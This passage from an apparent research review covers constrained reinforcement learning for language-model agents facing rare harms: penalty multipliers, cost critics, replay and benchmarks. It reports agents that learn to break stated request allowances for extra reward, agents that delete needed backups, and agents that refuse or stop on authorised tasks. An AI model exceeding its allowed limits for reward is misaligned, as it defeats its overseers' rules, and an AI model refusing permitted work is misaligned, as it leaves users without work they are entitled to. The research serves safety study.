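RePO, described earlier, applies a similar cut-off to each answer. Here it applies to the average. The supporting theorem has a short proof:

1. The best permitted policy exceeds no limit, so it pays no penalty.
2. The policy that maximises the penalised objective must therefore score at least as high after its own penalty as the best permitted policy does.
3. So it earns at least as much task reward, and its excess cost times λ is at most the difference between the two rewards.
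4. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, that difference is at most R_max. Setting λ to at least R_max/ε keeps the excess below ε.

Pandit and colleagues state the theorem for rewards whose absolute value is at most R_max. If rewards can be negative, the difference can reach 2 × R_max, so λ should be twice as large.

This penalty also solves the problem of the mixed policy. A policy that hurries in a share q of its episodes scores 0.80 + 0.10 × q, minus λ × max(0.0001 × q − 0.00001, 0). Up to q = 0.1 there is no penalty, so hurrying more often raises the score. Beyond that point, hurrying more often lowers the score for any λ above 1,000, so the best policy hurries in exactly 10% of its episodes.

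However, the algorithm has to estimate whether the average cost is above the limit, and one batch isn't enough to tell when harm is rare. A single disaster in 1,024 episodes raises the batch average to about 100 times the limit, so the penalty switches on for every disaster. It then acts as an ordinary penalty of λ per disaster, and with λ above 1,000 the policy learns to always be careful. To make use of the allowance, the algorithm would have to average cost over about a million episodes while the policy kept changing. An owner who would rather have no disasters at all may not mind.

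Pandit and colleagues also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model. They argue that rankings outweigh the safe and unsafe labels in its training, since five answers to one prompt give five labels but ten comparisons, and that this can push a safe answer's cost above zero. They found that the model also reacted to keywords. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the reply suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's model scored the reply as unsafe, while their classifier, trained only on the labels, scored it 0.05 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1. The classifier agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

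Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, including on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. This doesn't settle whether an adjusted penalty does better than a fixed one, because the main comparison changed both the cost model and the penalty, and the better cost model alone might explain the gain. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, because Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ without calculating R_max. They report that a reasonable λ was enough to keep the model safe.

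*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms inside a learned video simulator, makes a more direct comparison. Like Constrained GRPO, it standardises reward and cost separately and adjusts a multiplier. On one task, the robot finished without touching an obstacle in 48% of attempts with an adjusted multiplier and in 46% with the multiplier fixed at its starting value of 0.3. Including attempts with collisions, it finished 60% with the adjusted multiplier and 68% with the fixed one. The starting value mattered much more. Collision-free success was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few for the multiplier to recover from a bad starting value, so the designers still had to search for a good one by hand.

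### A test on clinical agents

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Constrained GRPO to train a language-model agent. The benchmark has 2,428 cases from real visits to general practitioners. Within ten turns, the agent questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and tests, and then treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. The safety cost is 1 if the agent makes the wrong choice between treating and referring. A second cost covers the price of tests.

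One study trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using Constrained GRPO and plain GRPO with a single combined reward. The reward weights were tuned for both methods. The test set had 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 who didn't.

| | Untrained | Plain GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Correct choice to treat or refer | 47.4% | 48.7% | 51.0% |
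| Needed referrals missed | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Unnecessary referrals | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Cost of tests per patient | $445 | $438 | $435 |

Constrained GRPO was better on every measure, but the difference in missed referrals was three patients. The difference in correct choices, 2.3 points, is no larger than the standard error of either figure. Chen and colleagues say the agent remains far from clinically acceptable safety.

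The test also provides little evidence about the effect of adjusting a multiplier. The safety limit was zero and the cost is never negative, so the multiplier could only rise, and Chen and colleagues capped it at 6 to keep training stable. Because the untrained agent chose wrongly in half of the cases, the multiplier probably reached the cap early and then acted as a fixed weight.

Even a large weight has no effect when every attempt at a case makes the same mistake. At the untrained agent's rate of missed referrals, all eight attempts in a group would miss the referral at least 42% of the time. Their costs would then be identical, so the group would provide no safety signal, just like a group with no harm. The single safety cost also counts an unnecessary referral as equal to a missed cancer. Separate costs with separate limits would let the designer treat them differently.

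### Costs that arise in every episode

Limits are easier to enforce when the agent incurs the cost all the time. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains a coordinating model that decides which language models and tools to run, and in what order. The model minimises cost while keeping reliability at a level the user chooses. The method sets the threshold for this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to guarantee an error rate. Training adjusts the policy and the threshold together. On two sets of multi-step reasoning questions, the system cost up to 30% less than other cost-saving methods without losing reliability.

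Cost and error rate are both easy to estimate, because every episode has a bill and wrong answers are common enough to count. If the error were a wiped database, conformal prediction would face the same shortage of data as the multiplier. In its basic form, it needs about 1/α past examples to guarantee an error rate of α, which is 100,000 examples for the owner's limit.

### An experiment that would decide it

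No published comparison varies only how rare the harm is. A useful experiment would train one agent in a restorable sandbox where some tasks have a live database beside a test copy. Changing the share of these tasks would set the hurried agent's disaster rate at, say, one in 10, one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. All the methods would use the same monitor and standardise reward and cost separately.

At each rate, researchers would compare a multiplier with a search over fixed penalties that uses the same total number of episodes. They would then train a third agent from scratch with its penalty fixed at the multiplier's final value. If this agent did as well as the one trained with the multiplier, the multiplier would be only an efficient way to search for a penalty. Halfway through some runs, the sandbox could make checks take more steps, so that the agent gained more by hurrying. A fixed penalty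 would then be too low, and researchers could see whether the multiplier still kept the agent within the limit.

The researchers should judge the saved models by their task success and their disaster rate on new tasks. They could measure the rarest disasters by testing only on tasks with a live database, then multiplying the disaster rate by the share of all tasks that have one. Judging by the arithmetic above, with batches of about 1,000 episodes, the multiplier would probably do well when one episode in 10 ends in disaster and lose most of its advantage somewhere below one in 1,000, where most batches contain no disasters. For harms that rare, a developer would do better to choose the penalty by hand and err on the high side.

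## Can training find the step that caused the harm?

Even a well-chosen penalty has to be assigned to the action that caused the harm. Suppose an agent moves a customer's database to a new server in 100 actions. In 1% of episodes, it deletes a backup at action 15 to free disk space. The final transfer, at action 95, has a 1% chance of failing and corrupting the data, whatever the agent did before. If the backup still exists, the agent restores the data and finishes. If not, the data is lost and a monitor records a cost of 1. This disaster is as rare as the hurried agent's, at one episode in 10,000, but the agent made the decision that led to it 80 actions before the harm.

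### One cost for every token

GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so a cost at the end counts equally against all 100 actions. Training then discourages checking the disk space as much as deleting the backup. With enough data, these errors cancel out because the agent also checks the disk space in harmless episodes, where the check gets a little credit.

A rare harm does not provide enough data to identify the step that caused it. Suppose the agent has 100 optional actions unrelated to the disaster and takes each of them in half of its episodes. Each action has a 5.5% chance of appearing in at least eight of ten disasters, so about five of the 100 will look like causes. With 100 disasters there would be almost no such coincidences, but if one episode in 10,000 ends in disaster, collecting that many takes about a million episodes.

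RLVP avoids this problem by attaching the penalty to the offending action, if a rule can identify that action. A rule may miss the backup deletion here, since deleting a backup is often routine and it matters in this case only because of something that happens 80 actions later.

### What a cost critic adds

A cost critic estimates the total cost to be expected from a given point in an episode. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give the standard definitions. V_C(s) is the expected future cost from situation s, Q_C(s, a) is the expected future cost after taking action a there, and the cost advantage is the difference:

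A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s)

Leaving out discounting, a perfectly accurate critic would give these values in the example:

| Point in the episode | Expected future cost |
|---|---|
| Just before action 15 | 0.0001 |
| After keeping the backup | 0 |
| After deleting the backup | 0.01 |
| After the transfer fails with no backup | 1 |

The deletion has a cost advantage of 0.0099 in every episode where it occurs, even if the transfer later succeeds. A batch of 1,024 episodes contains about ten deletions, but only one batch in ten contains a disaster, so the critic provides a much steadier signal than the disasters themselves. The critic also adds no penalty to the transfer command on average. Without a backup, the command raises the expected cost by 0.99 when it fails and lowers it by 0.01 when it succeeds, and these changes average to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

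Such a critic's estimate would also serve as a warning. It rises a hundredfold at action 15, so a system monitoring it could stop and ask the user 80 actions before any data was lost.

The critic learns by repeatedly moving its estimate for each situation towards the cost of the next step plus its estimate for the next situation. Over many updates, a harm therefore raises the estimates for earlier situations in the episode. Discounting weakens this effect with distance. With a factor of 0.99 per action, a cost of 1 adds only 0.45 to the estimate 80 actions earlier.

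PPO usually combines these step-by-step changes in the estimate, giving less weight to later ones. With a typical decay of 0.95 per step, a change 80 steps later has a weight of 1.7%. For a language model, each step is a token, and 80 actions may take thousands of tokens, so the weight is practically zero. Training then penalizes the deletion only if the critic's estimate is already right at action 15.

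### Why cost critics miss rare harm

Learning to predict a rare harm reduces a critic's error very little. A critic that always predicts zero cost has a mean squared error of 0.0001 just after action 15. A perfect critic's error is 0.000099, only 1% lower.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, noted that when the cost limit is close to zero, Lagrangian methods often either exceed it or meet it without completing the task. They attributed this to inaccurate critics. Their method learns a model of the environment and plans inside it. As a check that doesn't depend on the cost critic, it averages the predicted cost over the next few steps and scales this up to the length of the episode. They report nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The check would not help with the deleted backup, because the steps right after the deletion have zero cost.

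Gao, Ding and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes with the current policy to find the true expected cost and compared it with the critic's estimate, for both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. The critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in several environments.

This happens because an agent trying to reduce cost picks actions whose estimated cost is low, and some estimates are low only by mistake. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.2, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.1 three times out of four and 0.3 otherwise, so it averages 0.15. The critic then uses these low estimates as targets for earlier situations, which spreads the error.

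Underestimation does more harm in a cost critic than in a reward critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a study of training on fixed datasets, notes that a reward critic can be wrong about the amounts as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost limit depends on the amounts. To counter underestimation, the study trains several cost critics and uses their average estimate plus a multiple of their standard deviation. This higher estimate also rules out some safe policies.

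Gao, Ding and colleagues instead store unsafe situations in a memory and assign an extra cost to situations that resemble them. In their experiments, this greatly reduced violations while task performance stayed comparable. The memory holds unsafe samples from the previous version of the policy, so it would usually miss a harm that occurs once in ten batches.

### Why group-relative training has no critic

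GRPO drops the critic because the critic uses extra memory and is unstable when rewards are sparse. It uses a group average instead, which shows whether an attempt went better than others at the same task, but not where it began to go wrong.

*VinePPO* (2024) argues that value networks for language models are often inaccurate, and it scores individual steps by sampling instead. In a text-only task, the situation is just the text so far, so the model can write several continuations from any point. Their average return estimates the value of that point.

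This takes many samples when the harm is rare. After the deletion, only one continuation in 100 ends in disaster, so estimating the risk to within 10% of its value takes about 10,000 continuations. The sandbox must also restore the agent's files and databases before each one.

### Learning the distribution of costs

An ordinary critic predicts one number, the mean. *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (2023) notes that training on the mean favours a policy with a slightly lower but highly variable cost over one with a slightly higher but steady cost. A distributional critic predicts the whole range of possible outcomes. Marc Bellemare and co-authors introduced a version in 2017 that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns. Will Dabney and co-authors then developed quantile critics, which work as follows for costs:

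1. The critic outputs M numbers for each situation and action. Each estimates one quantile of the future cost, at levels (m − 0.5)/M for m = 1 to M. With M = 200, the levels run from 0.25% to 99.75%.
2. After each step, the training target for a quantile is the cost of that step plus the discounted quantiles that the critic predicts for the next situation.
3. The error δ is the target minus the current estimate.
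4. The loss multiplies the size of the error by the level τ if the estimate was too low, and by 1 − τ if it was too high.

At the 90% level, the quantile loss penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where about 10% of outcomes lie above it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the common Huber form of this loss, which squares small errors and grows linearly for large ones.

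The CVaR of the cost is then the average of the highest quantiles. Just after the deletion, 1% of outcomes have a cost of 1, so the top two of the 200 true quantiles are 1 and the rest are 0. The average of all 200 is 0.01, which is the expected cost, and the average of the top two is 1, which is the CVaR for the worst 1% of outcomes. A critic that had learned these quantiles would give both figures correctly.

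Qisong Yang and co-authors used a simpler method in their 2021 safety critic. It predicts only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the future cost and assumes a normal distribution, for which CVaR has an exact formula:

CVaR = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, and α is the risk level. After the deletion, μ is 0.01 and σ is about 0.1. At α = 5% the formula gives 0.22, close to the true 0.20. At α = 1% it gives 0.28, while the true value is 1, because an all-or-nothing cost is far from normally distributed.

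The same group switched to quantiles in 2023. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) explains that quantile critics are common in safe reinforcement learning because costs are sparse and the tail matters. Its method discards the lowest cost predictions to counter underestimation.

### DVPO and DFPO

Two recent methods bring distributional critics to language models. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) replaces PPO's critic with one that has three output heads, each predicting 200 quantiles of the return for every token. Averaging the heads steadies the estimates. DVPO calculates an advantage for each quantile, then averages these into a single number to update the policy.

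Most of the eight terms in the critic's loss shape the two tails of the distribution. They are meant to narrow the lower tail, which Zhu and colleagues regard mainly as noise from faulty rewards, and to widen the upper tail to encourage exploration.

In *DFPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replace the separate quantiles with a flow. The critic starts with 50 random numbers and learns velocities that move them until together they resemble the distribution of returns. Zhu, Xi and colleagues argue that the flow captures more about each situation than separate quantiles do.

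Both papers train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on rewards that are often wrong. For mathematics and science, each training label is the majority answer among five attempts by the original model. The table shows average scores in percent. The dialogue columns cover task-oriented conversations, and the last two columns are averages over seven mathematics and science benchmarks. The GRPO and PPO figures in those two columns come from the DVPO paper.

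| Method | Dialogue, DVPO paper | Dialogue, DFPO paper | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.26 | 86.26 | 34.64 | 34.64 |
| GRPO | 28.75 | 27.82 | 35.28 | 35.77 |
| PPO | 85.20 | 61.55 | 34.72 | 37.34 |
| DVPO | 86.79 | – | 39.70 | 39.63 |
| DFPO | – | 87.31 | 39.34 | 40.25 |

On dialogue, the distributional critics mainly prevented a collapse, since neither model scored much more than a point above the untrained one. The DFPO paper reports scores after 1,000 training steps, when PPO had also deteriorated. On the seven benchmarks, both methods gained about five points. Neither paper gives the spread across training runs for these scores, and much of the gain came from small competition sets. In the DVPO study, removing the control on the tails lowered the average from 39.63 to 36.44, and most of that drop came from two contests, AIME24 and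 AMC23.

The main experiments in the two papers report accuracy, task completion and stability under noisy rewards, but they don't measure harm. The policy learns from the average of the quantiles, so it doesn't become more cautious when the lower tail gets worse. In the DFPO study, adding the loss that fits both tails raised the average score only from 38.32 to 38.35.

Treating the lower tail as noise could do damage when the harm is rare. If a wiped database lowers the return, it falls in the part of the distribution that these methods are meant to narrow. DVPO's lowest quantile also marks the worst 0.5% of returns, and a disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes is far rarer than that. A safety version would need a separate critic for cost and a policy update that uses that critic's highest quantiles.

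### A tail that is missing from the data

A quantile critic learns by comparing its estimates with sampled outcomes. If no sampled episode contains the harm, every target is zero, so the best estimate is zero at every quantile level. Using the critic's own predictions as targets doesn't help, because those predictions reflect only what it has already learned. In 10,000 episodes the agent deletes about 100 backups, and the chance that none of these deletions ends in disaster is 37%. A critic trained on a sample without a disaster would fit the data correctly and predict no harm from the deletion.

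*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) argues that quantile regression is poorly suited to rare extreme values, and fits a generalised Pareto curve to the tail instead. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a limit on an extreme quantile of the cost and replays rare samples more often. Replay would help a critic retain what it learned from a disaster that has already happened. But if the loss is all-or-nothing, there are no intermediate losses to fit the curve to.

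A correct multiplier can also be useless if the learned cost model misses the harm. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0. The unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a real cost of 1, but the cost model was never trained on the unsafe event and predicts a cost of 0. Real violations keep raising the multiplier, but the policy trains on predicted costs, so the penalty stays at 0. The unsafe action therefore always scores 1 and the safe one 0. A developer would see the violations and the rising multiplier, but no change in the agent's behaviour.

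### Spreading one cost over the episode

If the episodes do contain harm, a separate model can learn where it began. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings in which a supervisor stopped each unsafe episode at the first violation. It trains a network to predict the episode's total cost from the steps so far. Each step then gets a cost equal to how much the prediction changed at that step, and any remaining error is added to the last step.

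In the database example, an accurate network would assign a cost of about 0.01 to the deletion and 0.99 to the failed transfer. An inaccurate network would assign costs to the wrong steps, but they would still add up to the original cost, so the best permitted policy and its multiplier would stay the same.

Redistributing the cost cut violations roughly fivefold in a simulated highway and with a simulated robot arm. Critics trained on the single cost predicted almost no cost until the violation, even when the car was already dangerously close to others. With the redistributed costs, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

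The unsafe policies that generated the data crashed often, so the network had many crashes to learn from. Gelo and colleagues also warn that it learns statistical associations, not causes. If the agent usually lists its backups just before deleting one, the network may attribute the harm to the harmless listing.

### A limit in every situation

Another approach is to limit cost in every situation, with a network supplying a separate multiplier λ(s) for each one. Zhang and colleagues define safety in terms of F(s), the discounted number of violations to be expected from situation s onwards. F is zero only if the agent never breaks the rule from there on. The network trains towards this target:

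λ(s) ← max( λ(s) + ρ × F(s), 0 )

The constant ρ sets how strongly the penalty responds. In the example, F is positive after the deletion and zero if the backup still exists, so the penalty rises where there is danger and does not affect safe migrations.

Zhang and colleagues use a target because adjusting the network's weights directly, as earlier methods did, distorts the size of the updates.

A limit in every situation still requires an accurate critic, because in practice F has to come from one. If the critic fails to predict the danger after the deletion, F is zero there and the penalty never rises.

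The theory also assumes that each action has one definite result. For an agent on the open internet, nearly every situation carries some tiny risk, so F is always positive and the penalties would keep rising. Allowing a small risk in each situation would stop this, but the critic would then have to distinguish a risk of one in 100,000 from one in 10,000. The experiments used simulated control tasks, where similar situations have similar numbers, whereas two of an agent's commands that differ by one folder name can have completely different consequences.

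### Replaying single decisions

A developer who can restore a sandbox can also test an action's effect by experiment. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this for agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. Their method, PCCC-RL, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts its tasks, and the system saves the state of the tools before every action.
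2. A predictor trained on earlier batches gives each action a provisional credit d.
3. The system picks some actions at random, each with a known probability q, and restores the saved state twice.
4. In one copy it repeats the agent's action, and in the other it takes an alternative. The same unchanged policy finishes both episodes, and D is the difference between their final scores.
5. An action that the system replayed gets the credit d + (D − d)/q. Any other action keeps d.
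6. The policy learns from these credits, minus penalties for two kinds of cost.

Dividing by q compensates for the actions the system did not replay. Suppose d = 0.1, q = 0.25 and the replay always shows a true difference of 1. A replayed action gets 0.1 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.7 and an unreplayed one gets 0.1, so the average is 0.25 × 3.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 1. When q is small, a single correction can be large enough to dominate a batch.

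The system must choose the alternative from the episode's history alone, without using the action it will be compared with. Otherwise the alternative could change with the action and make a bad decision look good.

Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model eight times with each method, using the same number of generated tokens. An answer passed only if both it and its supporting evidence were completely correct. The table shows the share of answers that passed on three sets of questions.

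| Training | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.30% | 29.50% | 48.05% |
| Cost limits, no replay | 51.83% | 31.03% | 50.36% |
| Replay without the correction | 52.52% | 32.96% | 50.36% |
| C3, another replay method | 55.82% | 35.93% | 52.38% |
| PCCC-RL | 56.71% | 36.82% | 52.17% |

PCCC-RL made large gains over GRPO, but its differences from C3 were smaller than the usual spread between runs. When Meng and colleagues gave PCCC-RL and a rival method identical replays for a single update, they found no clear difference, so the benefit built up over many updates. For the same number of generated tokens, PCCC-RL used about 14% more computation than training without replay. At the highest computing budget they compared on MuSiQue, both C3 and replaying actions uniformly did better than PCCC-RL. When they corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, PCCC-RL lost nearly all its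 advantage over replay without the correction.

The replays measured how each action contributed to a correct answer. For the two costs (unsupported claims and attempts to read the hidden answers), the method still used a learned prediction of future cost, in effect a cost critic. The experiments therefore don't show that replay can find which action caused a harm.

Replay could in principle find the step that caused the harm, but the harm rarely recurs. If the system replays the deletion and compares it with keeping the backup, both runs usually end well because the transfer fails only 1% of the time, so about one pair in 100 would contain a disaster.

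A developer who starts from a recorded disaster could do much better by making the transfer fail in every replay. If the replay starts before action 15, the agent will almost always keep the backup and recover. If it starts after action 15, the data is always lost. The developer could therefore start a replay from the middle of the episode and keep halving the remaining range, as programmers do to find the change that introduced a bug. About seven replays would locate the deletion among 100 actions.

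This search needs at least one disaster to start from and a sandbox that can restore all the relevant state. Meng and colleagues warn that live services and irreversible actions must be isolated or accurately simulated.

### A test for early warning

A good test of a cost critic is whether its estimate rises before the harm. Tetteh and Fleming ran such a test on the image scores in their racing task. For each step without a collision, they checked whether a collision followed within the next K steps, for six values of K from 1 to 40. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen step followed by a collision within K steps scores higher than a randomly chosen one that isn't. A useless signal gets 0.5.

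All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores tended to be lower before a collision. One of the signals had recognised collisions already under way with an AUC of about 0.8, so it is misleading to test only whether a signal detects harm in progress. Tetteh and Fleming also included a control that only counted steps. It scored between 0.512 and 0.614, so a critic for agents would have to do better than a step counter. They also adjusted the scores within each episode, to separate a warning at the right moment from a general indication that the episode is dangerous.

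For language-model agents, developers could build sandbox tasks where a known action, deleting a backup, creates the danger. Each task would have a second version where the same deletion is harmless because another backup exists. A critic that merely reacts to the word "delete" would raise its estimate in both. The values of K should go beyond 80 actions, since a warning one action before the data is lost comes too late to save the backup.

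AUC alone isn't enough to evaluate a critic when harm is rare. A critic that flagged 90% of episodes heading for disaster and 1% of the others would have a high AUC, but if one episode in 10,000 ended in disaster, it would raise more than 100 false alarms for each real one. Even a perfect critic would flag every deletion, although 99 in 100 end well. The test should therefore compare the critic's estimate with the true risk at each point, which developers can measure by restoring the sandbox and running many continuations.

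Researchers should then repeat the test with separate critics trained on data where the harm occurs in one episode in 10, 1,000 or 10,000, and test them all on a kind of harm that none of them saw in training. They should also train one agent with the critic's cost advantages and another with a single cost at the end of the episode, and count how many disasters each causes before it stops deleting backups it may still need.

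## Do trained agents become careful in new situations or merely passive?

An agent that stops causing harm during training may have learned to check before it acts, or it may only have learned to act less, and a safety score can't show which.

Suppose we add a passive agent to the careful and hurried administrators. It works like the careful agent but stops whenever a task calls for an irreversible command, as 40% of tasks do. Both agents have a disaster rate of zero, but the passive one finishes 48% of its tasks instead of 80%. Reporting the success rate alongside the safety score reveals this gap but doesn't explain it, because a clumsy agent that kept running out of steps might also finish 48%. The clumsy agent needs more skill, whereas the passive agent needs a better understanding of what it is allowed to do.

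### Success, violation and overcaution

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, therefore define three separate measures for each episode:

- Success: the agent reached the authorised goal, with the right inputs to its tools and the right final state.
- Violation: the agent attempted or completed a forbidden side effect.
- Overcaution: the task was legitimate and the agent failed it by refusing, stopping or avoiding a necessary step, at a point where a safe action would still have led to success.

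Ordinary mistakes count as overcaution only if the record of the episode shows that the agent misjudged the risk or its permissions. On these measures, the careful agent scores 80%, 0% and 0%, and the passive agent scores 48%, 0% and 40%. The passive agent's other failures are ordinary mistakes.

The stated aim is the highest success rate on authorised tasks, with the violation rate at or below a chosen limit. This has the same form as the constrained problem in the first view. Overcaution doesn't appear in the objective because an overcautious episode already counts as a failure. Labelling an episode as overcautious lets the developer see why the agent failed.

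To test agents, Yang and colleagues start from a harmful task and build three more versions with the same workflow and tools: one that is plainly harmless, one that looks risky but is authorised, and one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action. An agent that refused everything would avoid all the forbidden actions but finish none of the authorised tasks. The suite has 4,000 tasks, and a language model simulates the tools. The table shows six of the 17 systems tested.

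| System | Finished risky-looking authorised tasks | Blocked routine-looking forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

The first column includes failures from lack of skill as well as overcaution. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, also did badly on harmless tasks. But the uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B finished more than twice as many authorised tasks as the standard version, so caution probably explains most of the standard version's failures. In 16 of the 17 systems, the most common problem within a matched set of tasks was that the agent handled the forbidden version correctly but failed the authorised one.

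An agent can become more cautious and still finish more work. Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on model that revises an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has found out so far. Across ten systems, it raised completion of authorised tasks that looked risky by 18.2 points on average and blocking of forbidden actions by 5.4 points. The agents themselves did not change, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

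### When breaking a rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained agents on tasks that can separate care from passivity. In one type, the agent completes jobs either by local computation or through an outside service, and it may send the service only a set number of requests. The instructions state the allowance, but the tools let the agent exceed it. Every task meets two conditions:

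1. The agent can reach the basic goal without breaking the rule.
2. Some way of breaking the rule earns more reward than any strategy that obeys it.

To confirm the second condition, Shen calculates an upper bound on the reward an agent can earn while obeying the rule, then runs a rule-breaking attempt that earns more. The reward is accurate in these tasks because the extra requests do produce more finished jobs.

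Each task also has a second version with a larger allowance, which permits actions the original forbids but doesn't change their reward. A careful agent should use the larger allowance, while a passive one would not.

Shen used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One learned from the task reward alone, and the other also had 1 subtracted from its reward for any attempt that broke a rule. Neither saw examples of compliant behaviour. The agents exceed the allowance by choice, so the penalty only has to be larger than the extra reward from doing so. The table shows results for 24 new tasks, each attempted twice with each allowance. Work is scored from 0 to 1.

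| | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance: broke the rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Small allowance: broke the rule and gained by it | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Small allowance: work done | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Large allowance: used more than the small one | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Large allowance: work done | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Task reward alone made the agent more capable and less compliant, and a developer who looked only at completed work would have seen steady progress. On nine of these request-limited tasks, the untrained model never broke the rule in 36 attempts, while a version trained on task reward broke it in 32 of 36. Even when the tempting tasks made up only a quarter of the training mixture, the agent was still breaking the rule for gain in 97.9% of attempts after 128 updates.

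The agent trained with the penalty did not become passive. It did slightly more work than the untrained model with the small allowance and much more with the large one. It stayed within the small allowance in only three of the 48 attempts where it was allowed to exceed it. In one pair of attempts at the same task, it made 9 requests under the small allowance and 17 under the large one, and its work rose from 0.708 to 1.000.

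### Unfamiliar rules

During training, the allowance had applied to all the agent's accounts together. Shen then tested a new rule that gave each account its own allowance and didn't let the agent move unused requests between accounts. The agent trained with the penalty broke this rule in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the untrained model and 78 for the agent trained on task reward alone. Its violation rate was about twice as high as under the familiar rule.

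A harder test used workflows unlike those in training. The agent had to process data and publish a result, backed by a current test report and a valid approval. Partway through, the owner changed the testing rule and later the terms of approval, so the existing documents no longer counted even though the result was still correct. The agent had to obtain a new report and a new approval, so doing nothing would not satisfy the rules. The table shows how often agents finished without breaking a rule. The last four rows show this changing-evidence workflow in other lines of business.

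| Workflow | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence rules change | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Evidence rules and permissions change | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Warehouse operations | 77.1% | 52.1% | 87.5% |
| Financial settlement | 56.3% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Manufacturing quality | 58.3% | 35.4% | 83.3% |
| Public services | 27.1% | 33.3% | 45.8% |

In all six workflows, the agent trained with the penalty did all the real work, so its better compliance did not come from doing less. But the untrained model is a fairer comparison for judging whether the penalty taught caution, and in four of the six workflows the gain over it is smaller than the gain over the agent trained only on the task. Task-only training made the agent worse, which explains part of the 36-point gap in the first row. In the second row, where permission to use an outside vendor also lapsed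 and came back on new terms, the penalised agent still broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts.

Transfer from repair tasks to resource-sharing tasks was weaker still. Shen trained agents only on tasks where they repaired an artifact and published evidence that it worked. The penalised agent broke no rules in 48 attempts at such tasks. On new tasks about dividing up a limited resource, it exceeded the limit in 39 of 62 attempts, the same number as the untrained model. The agent trained on task reward alone did so in 46. On these tasks, the penalty kept training from making the agent worse but did not make it more careful than the untrained model.

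### Repairing an agent that already breaks rules

Shen also added the penalty after an agent had learned to break rules for reward. The table compares this agent with one that continued training on task reward alone from the same starting point. "Workshop" is the resource task in a different setting.

| Broke the rule | Continued on task reward | Continued with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Outside service | 91.7% | 70.8% |
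| Resource limits | 89.6% | 64.6% |
| Workshop | 95.8% | 72.9% |

The agent did at least about as much authorised work, but it still broke the rule in about seven attempts out of ten. One possible explanation is that a penalty has no effect under GRPO when every attempt in a group receives it. If 92% of attempts break a rule and attempts are independent, all eight attempts break it in about half of all groups of eight. Including the penalty from the start of training would work better than adding it once the habit is established.

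These experiments used one small model and tested one trained agent per method in each comparison. Shen notes that nobody has tested whether stronger models would acquire subtler violations. The rules were explicit, a program could check them, and the untrained model broke them in about a quarter of attempts on the request-limited tasks. None of these three conditions holds for an accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

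### Caution after further training

Developers often continue training a model after its safety training, and the later training may undo the earlier. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Another model scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. Most requests are legitimate but leave out a detail. In one example, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much larger. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it before safety training, but asked for the dose afterward.

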